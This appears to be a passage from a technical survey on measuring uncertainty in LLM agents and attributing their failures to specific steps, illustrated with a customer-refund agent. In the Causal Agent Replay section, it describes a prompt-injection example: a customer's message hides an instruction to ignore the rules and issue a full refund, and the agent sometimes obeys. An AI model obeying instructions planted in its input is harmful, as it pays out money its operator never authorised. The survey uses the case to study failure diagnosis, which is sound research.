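| Ambiguity in the task (aleatoric) | The customer bought two lamps and says "the lamp" | Ask the customer |
| Missing knowledge (epistemic) | The agent doesn't know the shop's rule on broken goods | Look it up, or pass the case to someone else |
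| Tools and surroundings | The order record lags behind the payments | Query again, or check another source |
| Accumulated errors | The agent misread the order number, and every later step relies on it | Go back and plan again |
| Other agents | A second agent approves the refund because the first sounded sure | Weigh the claims, arbitrate, keep dissenting views |

The sources overlap, since a faulty tool can cause the misreading that later steps build on. Accumulated errors are especially hard to detect from confidence, because a step can be right given what came before it. An agent that has opened the wrong order may calculate that order's refund correctly and have good reason to be confident in its arithmetic. Agents that work from screenshots have the same problem when they misread the screen and then reason soundly from the misreading.

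Agreement among agents can also be misleading, because a record of their votes doesn't show whether they judged independently. Suppose three agents each judge claims correctly 80% of the time, and valid and invalid claims are equally common. If all three independently call a claim valid, the odds in its favour are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. If the second and third agents just repeated the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues (2026) that tests whether each agent would have voted differently without seeing the others' messages, and discounts the votes that change.

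### A run as a sum of uncertainties

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe a run without listing its states. At turn i, the agent chooses an action Aᵢ based on the conversation so far, and the user or a tool returns an observation Oᵢ. The environment state Eᵢ contains the conversation, which the agent can read, and the shop's database, which it can see only through tools. If U is entropy, the uncertainty of the whole run is

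U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ],

where E₀ is the task and O₀ the user's first request. The terms in brackets are the uncertainty about what the agent will do and about what it will get back.

No term in this sum can be negative, so the total never falls as the agent takes more turns. The sum is therefore a poor description of an agent that investigates to reduce its uncertainty. In the earlier refund example, the agent believed with probability 0.7 that a claim was valid, and a check would come back "valid" with probability 0.66. The result of the check adds 0.92 bits to the sum, even though the check is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the claim from 0.88 bits to 0.43.

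Oh and colleagues propose to count such turns as reductions. An action qualifies if it is interactive, meaning that it seeks information or confirmation from a user or a tool, and evidential, meaning that the conversation and the shop's rules support it. For these actions, they replace the turn's contribution with

−I(Oᵢ; O₀ | the rest of the conversation),

the information that the observation provides about the user's first request. All other turns add uncertainty as before. Reading an order and asking the customer to confirm a choice can thus reduce the total. Thinking, issuing the refund and reporting the result add to it.

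The proposal matches the intuition that a check and a payment should count differently, but Oh and colleagues present it as a prototype and don't report testing it. Someone must classify each action, and a wrong label can turn an increase into a reduction. The formula also measures information about the request, which may not be what the agent needs to know. For example, an order record that shows an earlier refund settles whether to pay, but it may provide little information about what the customer was asking for.

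The observation terms are hard to estimate too. Oh and colleagues simulated customers with a language model, so they knew the true probability of each customer message. The agent's estimates differed markedly from these probabilities. A separate language model, prompted to predict the next message as an impartial observer, was more accurate in many cases.

### Estimating confidence

Most researchers therefore measure only the uncertainty of the agent's actions. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares the main ways to measure it.

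| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave to each token it wrote | A score for each turn, combined into one for the run |
| Agreement | The recorded run and several reruns of the same task | The average similarity between the recorded run and the reruns |
| Stated confidence | The transcript and a request for a judgement | A probability of success |

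Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If an action has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, a common score is their geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L).

An action with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.74, their geometric mean. The scores for each turn are then combined into one for the run. If the turns score 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, the run scores 0.82 using the average, 0.6 using the lowest and 0.9 using the last. The token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce those words, so an agent that always pays refunds at once can score close to 1 even on a refund it should have refused.

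To measure agreement, Bouchard and Chauhan reran each task three times with some randomness in the model's choices. One of their scores divides the number of action types found in both of two runs by the number found in at least one. If the recorded run reads the order, issues a refund and writes to the customer, and a rerun skips only the refund, their similarity is 2/3. This score ignores details, so refunds of 20 and 200 count as the same action. For another score, a separate language model judges whether two runs reached the same outcome. Neither score can reveal a mistake that the agent makes in every run.

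Stated confidence is the easiest to collect when the model doesn't reveal its token probabilities. The model reads the transcript, answers whether the run succeeded, and gives the probability that its answer is right. If it answers "no" with probability 0.9, its confidence that the run succeeded is 0.1. Lin and colleagues instead asked for two numbers at every step, the agent's confidence in its current action and its forecast for the whole task. Unlike a single number at the end, these can show where in a run the agent became less sure.

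### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

A confidence score is calibrated if the agent succeeds in 80% of the cases where the score is 0.8, and likewise for every other value. Multiplying the confidences of a run's steps can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole run, even if every step's confidence is calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this using an example with two steps and a fair coin.

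Suppose a run has two steps, each step succeeds with probability 1/2, and the run succeeds only if both steps do. A score of 1/2 for each step is calibrated, and the product of the two scores is 1/4.

- If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the run succeeds with probability 1/2.
- If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds.

The first case is like an agent opening an order, which may be the wrong one, and then calculating the refund from it. The second could arise if only one replacement lamp is left and the agent tries to reserve it for a different customer in each of the two steps. The steps have the same confidences in both cases, so no formula that uses only those confidences can give the right answer for both.

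For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their successes. With p₁ = p₂ = 1/2, this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1.

An agent has more chances to make a mistake in a longer run. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.95 and the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.60. Without independence, that chance can be anything from 0.5, if no run contains more than one failure, to 0.95, if the steps always fail together. An explainer who knows only how reliable each step is can claim that at least half the runs will be free of mistakes, but would need to know how the failures are related to claim that about 60% will be.

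The chain rule of probability gives the exact answer. If Yₜ is 1 when step t succeeds, then

P(all T steps succeed) = Πₜ P(Yₜ = 1 | all earlier steps succeeded).

In the coin example, the probability that both steps succeed is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 when the steps always succeed together and 1/2 × 0 = 0 when they exclude each other. An agent's confidence in a step is usually not the probability that the step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, because the agent can't tell which of its earlier steps were wrong.

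Lin and colleagues also give a formula for how far the two can differ. Let p be the ordinary chance that a step succeeds, R the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρ the correlation between the two events. The conditional chance of success exceeds p by

ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R).

A weak dependence between steps can matter a great deal late in a long run. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the difference is 0.01 early in the run, when R is 0.9. By the time R has fallen to 0.2, the difference is 0.06, which cuts the step's chance of failure from 10% to 4%.

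The argument also depends on what counts as a successful step. So far, a step succeeds if it does its own job. Alternatively, a step could count as successful if the task can still succeed afterwards. A first step that makes the second one fail would then count as a failure, and the run would succeed exactly when every step did. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is working, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating the chance that the whole run succeeds.

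An agent's overconfidence can distort the product of its step confidences more than dependence between its errors does. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate among answers with similar confidence. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. In the one condition where they detected dependence between errors, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.468 and dependence shifted it by 0.048.

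Success on one question depends little on success on an unrelated one, though. When a model acted in a simulated household, where each step builds on the last, multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave a 0.49 chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, but the observed rate was 0.62. For 50 steps, the calculated chance was 0.14 and the observed rate was 0.27.

### Carrying doubt from one step to the next

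Several methods try to model this dependence instead of assuming it away. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, turn a run into a graph whose nodes are messages, actions and tool results. A program links each step to earlier ones that it follows, repeats, extends or responds to, using the similarity of their texts and other cues. It then calculates the risk at step t as

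Rₜ = λ_u Uₜ + λ_h Hₜ,

where Uₜ is the step's own uncertainty, Hₜ is the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps, and the λs are weights. The inherited part is mainly a weighted average over the linked steps, in which older links count for less.

Suppose the refund agent had an uncertainty of 0.8 about which order the customer meant, and then calculated the amount with an uncertainty of 0.1. If only the uncertainty about the order carries over to the calculation and both weights are 0.5, the calculation's risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. The risk is well above 0.1, even though the arithmetic was easy, because the agent may have used the wrong order.

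Ma and colleagues tested the method on six open models and three benchmarks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3.5-27B, the average over the benchmarks was 0.656, a small gain over the 0.608 of the best earlier method. For MiniMax-M2.7, the gain was also small, from 0.694 to 0.718. They motivate the links by showing that the riskiest steps of failed runs were highly repetitive, but they give no figure for successful runs, which may be repetitive too.

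Lin and colleagues review other methods that calculate different things:

- SAUP, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), adds up the steps' uncertainties with learned weights, so that doubt counts for more in a critical situation.
- UProp, by Duan and colleagues (2025), samples alternative courses of action and estimates how much each decision adds to the uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge.
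- Donaldson and colleagues (2026) connect the stages of a document-search agent in a probabilistic graph and calculate the chance that each stage was faulty.
- Tran-Truong and Le (2026) treat a run as random movement among a few broad conditions until it ends in success or failure.

The last approach can represent an agent that recovers from mistakes, which multiplying the steps' success probabilities cannot do. In an invented example, an agent that is on track finishes successfully with probability 0.5, fails with probability 0.1, and gets into difficulty with probability 0.4. From there, it is equally likely to get back on track or fail. If r is the chance of eventual success for an agent on track, then r = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5r, so r = 0.625. For an agent in difficulty, the chance is half that, or about 0.31. The calculation assumes that an agent's prospects depend only on its present condition,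 so whoever uses it has to choose conditions for which this is roughly true.

### How well the scores predict failure

Oh and colleagues tested simple averages of turn scores on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench benchmark for customer-service agents. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, each attempted 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks once. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across two scores based on token probabilities and one based on stated confidence, with the highest value coming from GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four of its telecom tasks, so its results there are unreliable. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so an agent may become more certain of its next action without getting closer to solving the problem.

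Bouchard and Chauhan ran a broader comparison with five models, three sets of τ²-bench tasks and one set from another tool-use benchmark, BFCL-v4. This gave 20 combinations of model and task set. For each combination, they took the best AUROC that each type of score achieved:

| Type of score | Extra work per task | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
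| Stated or implied confidence | One more model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions | Three reruns | 0.705 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three reruns and comparisons of their messages | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by a model | Three reruns and three judgements | 0.686 |

The differences among the top three are too small to rank them. Picking the best result after the fact favours types with many variants, and agreement on actions had four variants while judging the outcome had only one. Token probabilities had at least a dozen variants and still did badly. On telecom tasks, one such score for Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.23, depending on how turns were combined. Scores of this type did worse than guessing in 91 of 240 tests.

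Agreement between reruns can also be a poor predictor of success. Judged agreement reached an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but only 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where the agent succeeded 11% of the time. Most reruns there failed as the recorded run had, so agreement was often a sign of consistent failure. Each rerun also included a new conversation with the simulated customer, so the agent was not the only source of disagreement. When Bouchard and Chauhan fixed the transcript and resampled only gpt-4o-mini's next action on the airline tasks, AUROC was at most 0.59. Unlike the reruns, this method could locate doubt at a particular step, but it is weaker evidence about the outcome.

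Lin and colleagues asked whether an agent's forecast adds any information beyond how long the agent has been working. They compared the forecast with a simple formula, fitted to other runs, that predicts success from the step number alone. In HotpotQA, agents searched for answers to 300 questions, with at most six steps per question. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, they had up to 50 steps per task.

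| Model and task | Forecast: calibration error | Forecast: AUROC | Step number: calibration error | Step number: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.046 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.53 | 0.021 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.29 | 0.009 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, neither difference remained statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. A fourth, stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same questions. Its forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, but their calibration error was 0.248. On ALFWorld, the step number did better on both measures. Whether a forecast is useful therefore depends on the model and the task, so anyone citing one in an explanation should first test it on similar runs.

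The AUROC for ALFWorld compares moments from different steps as well as from different runs. Successful runs end early, so most late moments belong to runs that will fail. The step number therefore gets a high AUROC, although it can't distinguish two runs that are both at step 10. The same effect lowers Llama's AUROC, because its average forecast rose from roughly 0.6 in the first ten steps to over 0.8 in the last ten, while the remaining runs became less likely to succeed. Llama's AUROC of 0.29 therefore doesn't show that its forecasts ranked runs wrongly at any given step.

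A low calibration error can be misleading too. Lin and colleagues adjusted Llama's forecasts to match the success rates in other runs, and the error fell below 0.001. But the adjusted forecast was about 11% every time, the share of all steps that belonged to successful runs, so it contained no information about which runs would fail.

Averaging over a whole run can hide further errors. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth, which few runs reached. Both models tested on ALFWorld became more overconfident about the task as their runs went on, but their confidence in individual steps was too low throughout. A report that an agent was "80% confident" near the end of a run should therefore specify whether the number refers to its next action or to the whole task.

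### What a score adds to an explanation

A score for each step can show where the agent could easily have acted differently. Suppose an explainer takes the refund agent's transcript up to the moment before the refund and samples the next action ten times. If four of the samples are checks, the explainer can say that the agent could easily have checked, which can't be determined from the recorded run alone. If all ten are refunds, the agent consistently skips the check at that point. The scores help explain the agent's behavior even when they predict the outcome poorly.

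Changing the agent's inputs can help show what kind of doubt a score reflects. Lin and colleagues cite a method by Hou and colleagues (2024) that clarifies a request in several ways and attributes disagreement between the clarified versions to ambiguity. Similarly, an explainer could give the agent the missing shop rule, or repeat a query to the order system, and see whether the doubt disappears. Oh and colleagues point out that a step often has several valid actions, so some of the apparent doubt may reflect a choice between equally good replies rather than uncertainty about the right action.

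None of this shows that the doubtful step caused the outcome. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues could identify mistakes exactly because a planning program calculated how many steps remained to the goal after each action. At the first mistake in a run, the two models' confidence in their action averaged 0.86 and 0.84. Someone who looks for the cause of a failure at the least confident step could easily miss a mistake the agent was sure about.

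Even the first mistake in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Only 10% of the Qwen3.5-9B runs with a mistake succeeded, while the published figures imply that about 78% of the runs without one did. But hard tasks may produce both mistakes and failures. In 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to within its earlier distance of the goal, so at least half of all runs with a mistake recovered the lost ground and still failed. The mistake may have left too few of the 50 steps allowed per run, or something later may have gone wrong. The links in Ma and colleagues' graph don't establish the cause either, because they show that one step resembles or follows another, not that changing the first would have changed the second.

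The same gap between doubt and effect matters when someone decides whether to interrupt an agent. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention i, given the history h, as

A(i, h) = E[U | do(i), h] − E[U | continue, h],

where U now stands for the value of the result. In the earlier refund example, an agent with a 30% chance of paying an invalid claim expected −5 from refunding at once and 3.4 from checking first. Making it check has an advantage of 8.4. If the order system is down, the check costs 1 and reveals nothing, so the advantage is −1, although the agent's doubt and the risk of a wrong payment are exactly the same. To find out whether a step mattered in a finished run, an explainer likewise has to change that step and see what follows.

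## Finding the step that caused a language-model agent's failure

Failure attribution means identifying the step or agent that caused a run to fail. If an agent refunds a customer twice, its developer needs to know whether to change how it reads messages, checks orders or decides to pay. The step that issued the second refund may only have carried out an earlier decision. Most methods select a step by analyzing the record of the run. A few change a step and run the agent again from there, which takes more computation but tests whether the step made a difference.

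### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents take turns on a task, such as answering a question that requires web searches. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and last up to 130 steps.

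Each failed run has a label that identifies its decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the corrected run, the steps before the mistake stay as recorded, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents act correctly after it. Taken literally, this definition makes the first mistake decisive in any run that could still have succeeded, even if the mistake was trivial. If the refund agent misspells the customer's name at step 1 and skips the order check at step 3, the misspelling counts as decisive, because the corrected run also includes the order check and so avoids the double payment. The annotators avoided such labels by choosing the most serious mistakes, a judgement that Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective.

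Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. They worked from the logs without testing any corrections, so each label reflects what they believed a correction would have done.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. GPT-4o was most accurate at finding the step when it read one step at a time (14.2%), and at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log (53.5%).

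The 14.2% is a plain average of four results. When GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task, it found the step in 25.5% of the short runs and 7.0% of the long ones. Without the answer, it found the step in 15.3% of the short runs and 8.8% of the long ones. Picking a step at random would succeed in 19.1% and 4.2%, so on the short runs GPT-4o did worse than chance unless it had the answer. It was more useful for spotting patterns across runs. With all three ways of reading the long runs, it identified the agent that caused the most failures.

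### What judges can do in late 2026

Without any special method, newer models do much better than the 14% that papers from 2026 still cite as the state of the art. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked several of them to name the step that caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Terra was right in 52.4% of short runs and Claude Opus 5 in 50.8%, and both were right in 35.7% of long runs. The percentages imply that the test set has only 28 long runs, so a single answer changes the figure for long runs by 3.6 points.

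In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show the judge how the steps depend on one another. In the DeFA method, a language model links each step to the later steps that use its content and lists the steps that look suspicious. It then traces where each suspicious step got its information and whether later steps repeated or corrected the error. Finally, it chooses the decisive error from the steps it has traced. In one run, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. They retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA identified step 16 as the decisive error because the table contained the missing film.

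A method from October 2026 works without asking a model for its opinion. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call it SOAP. They feed failed runs to an open language model and record its activations for each step as a vector. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main directions in which these vectors vary describe ordinary behaviour. If q is a step's average squared projection onto a chosen band of these directions, its score is

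S = 1 / (q + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Steps that don't resemble ordinary ones have a low q and so a high score.

Later steps can look worse than the mistake that led to them, for example when an agent clicks the wrong link and then makes a series of failed attempts to recover. SOAP therefore adds part of the later steps' scores to the steps they depend on:

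new score of step i = Sᵢ + γBᵢ.

Here Bᵢ is the average score of the steps after i, weighted by how much attention the model paid to step i while reading each one. Suppose the refund agent misreads an order number (score 2), looks up that order (score 1) and gets an error (score 2.5). Without the correction, SOAP would blame the last step. If the attention weight on the misreading is 1 from the lookup and 0.8 from the error, then B for the misreading is (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5)/1.8 = 1.67. With γ = 0.6, the misreading's new score is 3.0, while the other two steps score 2.5 each.

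SOAP needs no step labels to build these scores, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings, including the band of directions. Before the correction for later steps, SOAP found the right step in 39.2% of short runs with the chosen band and 12.2% with all directions. This difference fits the finding in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that raw activations separate the decisive step from other steps only to a limited extent.

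Published accuracies for DeFA and SOAP are hard to compare because the researchers used different models and test runs. Both groups also tested ErrorProbe, an earlier method that has a language model propose and verify possible errors. The table therefore compares each new method with ErrorProbe on the same model and runs.

| Method and model | Runs tested | Right step | ErrorProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
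| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 52.7% | 43.5% |
| DeFA, Qwen3.8-Max | All 184 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| DeFA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | All 184 | 48.9% | 36.4% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | Half of the short runs | 47.6% | 39.7% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | Half of the long runs | 34.5% | 21.8% |

Both methods improve on ErrorProbe by 8 to 13 points, but these results can't show which is better. Long runs remain a problem. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 or more steps.

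Exact accuracy also exaggerates DeFA's advantage for a developer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it named the exact step in 17.9% of runs, but it came within one step in 46.7% and within three in 68.5%. DeFA's figures were 52.7%, 57.1% and 71.7%. The whole-log judge often missed by only one step, perhaps because it miscounted.

DeFA scored 80.3% and the simple judge 69.7% on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with deliberately inserted errors. Either the inserted errors are easier to spot or their labels are less ambiguous, so the 80.3% is weak evidence of how well DeFA handles failures that arise naturally.

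Zheng and colleagues argue that small models' activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers reveal. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on runs with labelled errors. For Qwen 7B, a probe identified the faulty step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples that the prompted model never saw. Decisive errors in the short runs also tend to come early, so a probe could do fairly well by learning where errors usually occur. Zheng and colleagues don't compare their probes with a guess based on position alone.

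### Deciding again from a recorded step

All these methods aim to match an annotator's opinion. *Causal Agent Replay* tests a step's effect directly. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the run as a structural causal model (SCM). At step k, the agent has a state sₖ, which consists of its instructions, its tools and the conversation so far. It draws an action aₖ from its policy π(· | sₖ), and a tool returns an observation oₖ. At the end, a scoring function gives the run an outcome between 0 and 1. The program can change one step in five ways and then let the agent continue:

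| Operation | What it does at step k | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | Draws the action again from the same policy | Let the agent decide again whether to pay |
| do_action | Fixes the action | Make the agent check the order |
| do_observation | Replaces the tool's result | Show the earlier refund in the order record |
| do_context | Edits the conversation so far | Delete a sentence from the customer's message |
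| do_policy | Switches to another model from here on | Let a different model finish the case |

Because the agent acts partly at random, the program repeats each continuation many times and reports how often the run fails, with a confidence interval. Attribution relies mainly on do_resample, which changes only the random draw.

In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent obeys the hidden instruction 30% of the time (an invented figure) and always carries out its decision.

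| Step drawn again | Chance of a wrong refund | Reduction from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2. Decide to refund | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 1 | 0 |

The harmless lookup appears to matter as much as the decision. This is because restarting the agent from step 1 also makes it decide again at step 2, and the new decision prevents the refund. Any step before the real cause can show an effect for the same reason, so the size of an effect doesn't identify the cause.

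Shah solves this with the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is step 2. Deciding again at a later step no longer prevents the failure.

The last chance to prevent a failure may come well after the error that led to it. Suppose the agent misreads an order number at step 1 and rereads the message at step 4, where it has a 20% chance of catching the mistake. With enough reruns, the rule picks step 4, whereas an annotator for Who&When would probably pick step 1. The rule's answer can also depend on the number of reruns. If the agent had a 5% chance of noticing the error and cancelling the refund while writing the confirmation, about one of 20 reruns would succeed, too few for the interval to exclude zero. With 200 reruns, about ten would succeed, and the rule would pick the confirmation instead of the decision.

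Resampling also finds nothing when the agent makes the same mistake every time. If the agent always obeyed hidden instructions, no step would show an effect, so the rule could not pick one. Deleting the instruction with do_context would still reveal its effect.

do_resample estimates the effect of an intervention on the rest of the run. It keeps the recorded history but draws new noise from step k onwards, whereas a counterfactual would also keep the later noise. The result doesn't depend on which compatible SCM is right, because the agent and its tools produce the continuations themselves. The only remaining uncertainty is statistical and comes from the limited number of reruns.

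### A failure that needs two errors

Some runs fail only because two steps both go wrong. Changing one step at a time can't divide responsibility between them, so Causal Agent Replay also computes Shapley values, as the effect decomposition did for several agents.

Shah tested this on a synthetic model with three steps in which the run ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total effect is 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability q = 0.3 when drawn again. The chance of a bad ending is therefore 0.09 if the program redraws both steps, 0.3 if it keeps one at its recorded action, and 1 if it keeps both. Averaging over the two orders in which the steps can join gives each of them

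½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for the third step. It reported a total of 0.909, against the exact 0.91. (The rounded values for the two faulty steps add up to 0.89. Rounding and a small estimate for the third step account for the difference.)

Redrawing one step at a time would give an effect of 0.91 for the earlier faulty step, because the later one is then redrawn too, and 0.70 for the later step. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect. The nearly equal split is better evidence for the Shapley estimates than their total of 0.909, because the contributions in each order add up to the difference between keeping every step and keeping none, apart from sampling noise. The total would therefore be about right even if the split were wrong.

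Shah validated both methods only on synthetic models with known causes, and the refund example is a demonstration with simulated tools. The synthetic steps are also easier to combine than real ones. Computing Shapley values sometimes requires redrawing an early step while keeping a later one as recorded. If the redrawn step looks up a different order, the recorded refund may no longer make sense. The published tests don't show how often this happens in real runs or how it affects the scores.

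### Repairing a failed run

Instead of letting the agent decide again, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model write a better version of each step. It proposes three small corrections, and the program checks whether the run would then succeed. The step's causal responsibility score is

CRS = 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

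If several corrections work, the program keeps the smallest as the minimal repair. It measures size by comparing the old and new tokens position by position. Replacing one digit of an order number counts as a small change, but adding a word at the beginning can count as a complete rewrite because it shifts every later token.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How the program checked the repair |
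|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | A model predicted the outcome |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | The program ran the code |
| SealQA Hard, web research | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | A model predicted the outcome |
| MedBrowseComp, medical web research | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | A model predicted the outcome |
| Total | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) | |

The MBPP counts don't add up. Bonagiri and colleagues report 523 successes and 488 failures, which makes 1,011 runs, but they give the total as 947 in their results and 974 in their description of the data. If the number of successes is right, the overall repair rate is 44.9% with a total of 947 (and so 424 failures), or 44.0% with a total of 974. If the number of successes is wrong instead, the overall repair rate stays at 42.7%, but the reported accuracy of 55.2% before repair is too high. None of these corrections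 changes the overall findings much.

The way the program checked the repairs is a bigger problem. It ran the corrected version only on MBPP, which accounts for 201 of the 555 repairs. (According to one passage in the appendix, it also ran it on GSM8K, but according to the description of that experiment, a model predicted the outcome.) In the other cases, nobody knows whether the agent would have used the corrected step properly. People checked 30 repairs from each web benchmark and accepted 91% of the ones they could judge on SealQA Hard and 86% on MedBrowseComp. With samples this small, the true rates could be as low as about 70%.

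### Repairable steps and causes

A successful repair at a step doesn't show that the step caused the failure. If the refund agent misreads an order number, looks up the wrong order and then approves the refund, someone could repair the run at the last step by replacing the approval with "refuse, because the shop has already paid". The approval then gets a score of 1, although the agent couldn't have known from the record it opened that the shop had already paid. The score shows only that someone with the right information could still have saved the run at that step.

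The model that wrote CausalFlow's repairs often had such information, because its instructions included the correct answer to the task, though they also said not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell by 21 points on SealQA Hard and 6 points on MedBrowseComp, hardly changed on GSM8K, and rose by 6 points on MBPP. So some repairs on the web tasks probably worked because they brought in the answer.

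A single failed run can have many repairable steps. In a separate test on 100 failed GSM8K runs, Bonagiri and colleagues generated five corrections per step and found 615 steps, an average of about six per run, for which at least two corrections worked. This seems to conflict with their statement that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps, and a developer with six candidate steps still has to find the original error.

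The score can also miss a cause, because all three proposed corrections may be bad, and it can be high by luck. If simply rerunning the agent from some step succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Redrawing the original step, as Causal Agent Replay does, would show how often the agent succeeds without a correction. If a correction succeeds in 80% of reruns and an unedited redraw succeeds in 20%, that is good evidence that the correction's content matters.

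Bonagiri and colleagues report that 68% to 84% of the steps with a score of 1 have a correction that works. By their definition, the figure should be 100%, since a step gets a score of 1 only if a correction worked. They don't explain the gap, but it may be because some corrections failed when the program rechecked them.

The repairs may still be useful to developers, who can try them on new tasks. On MBPP, though, a simpler method that criticised and rewrote the whole program repaired 80.3% of its failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate. On GSM8K, CausalFlow's repairs raised accuracy from 75.0% to 88.1%, the same as the model scored without CausalFlow. The agent had initially scored lower because it had to record its reasoning in separate, labelled steps.

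### Keeping the noise in generated text

To work out what an agent would have done in the same run if something had been different, an explainer has to hold fixed the noise in the agent's choice of words. Two 2024 papers, by Chatzi and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues, describe how to do this one token at a time with the Gumbel-max model. The explainer treats the possible tokens as the outcomes, infers the noise behind the recorded token, changes the prompt or the model, and chooses again with the same noise.

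Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, show why the token-level method can go wrong for agents. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear in the woods. It can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it hides. The question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. The token-level method makes "2" more likely because the agent wrote "2" in the woods, so it predicts that an agent that hid from a bear would be more inclined to face a lion.

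Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the action. Their method has three steps:

1. Classify the recorded action by its meaning, here cautious or bold, and infer the noise behind that meaning.
2. Use the same noise to find how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Divide the probability of each meaning among the actions that have it, in proportion to how likely the agent ordinarily is to choose them.

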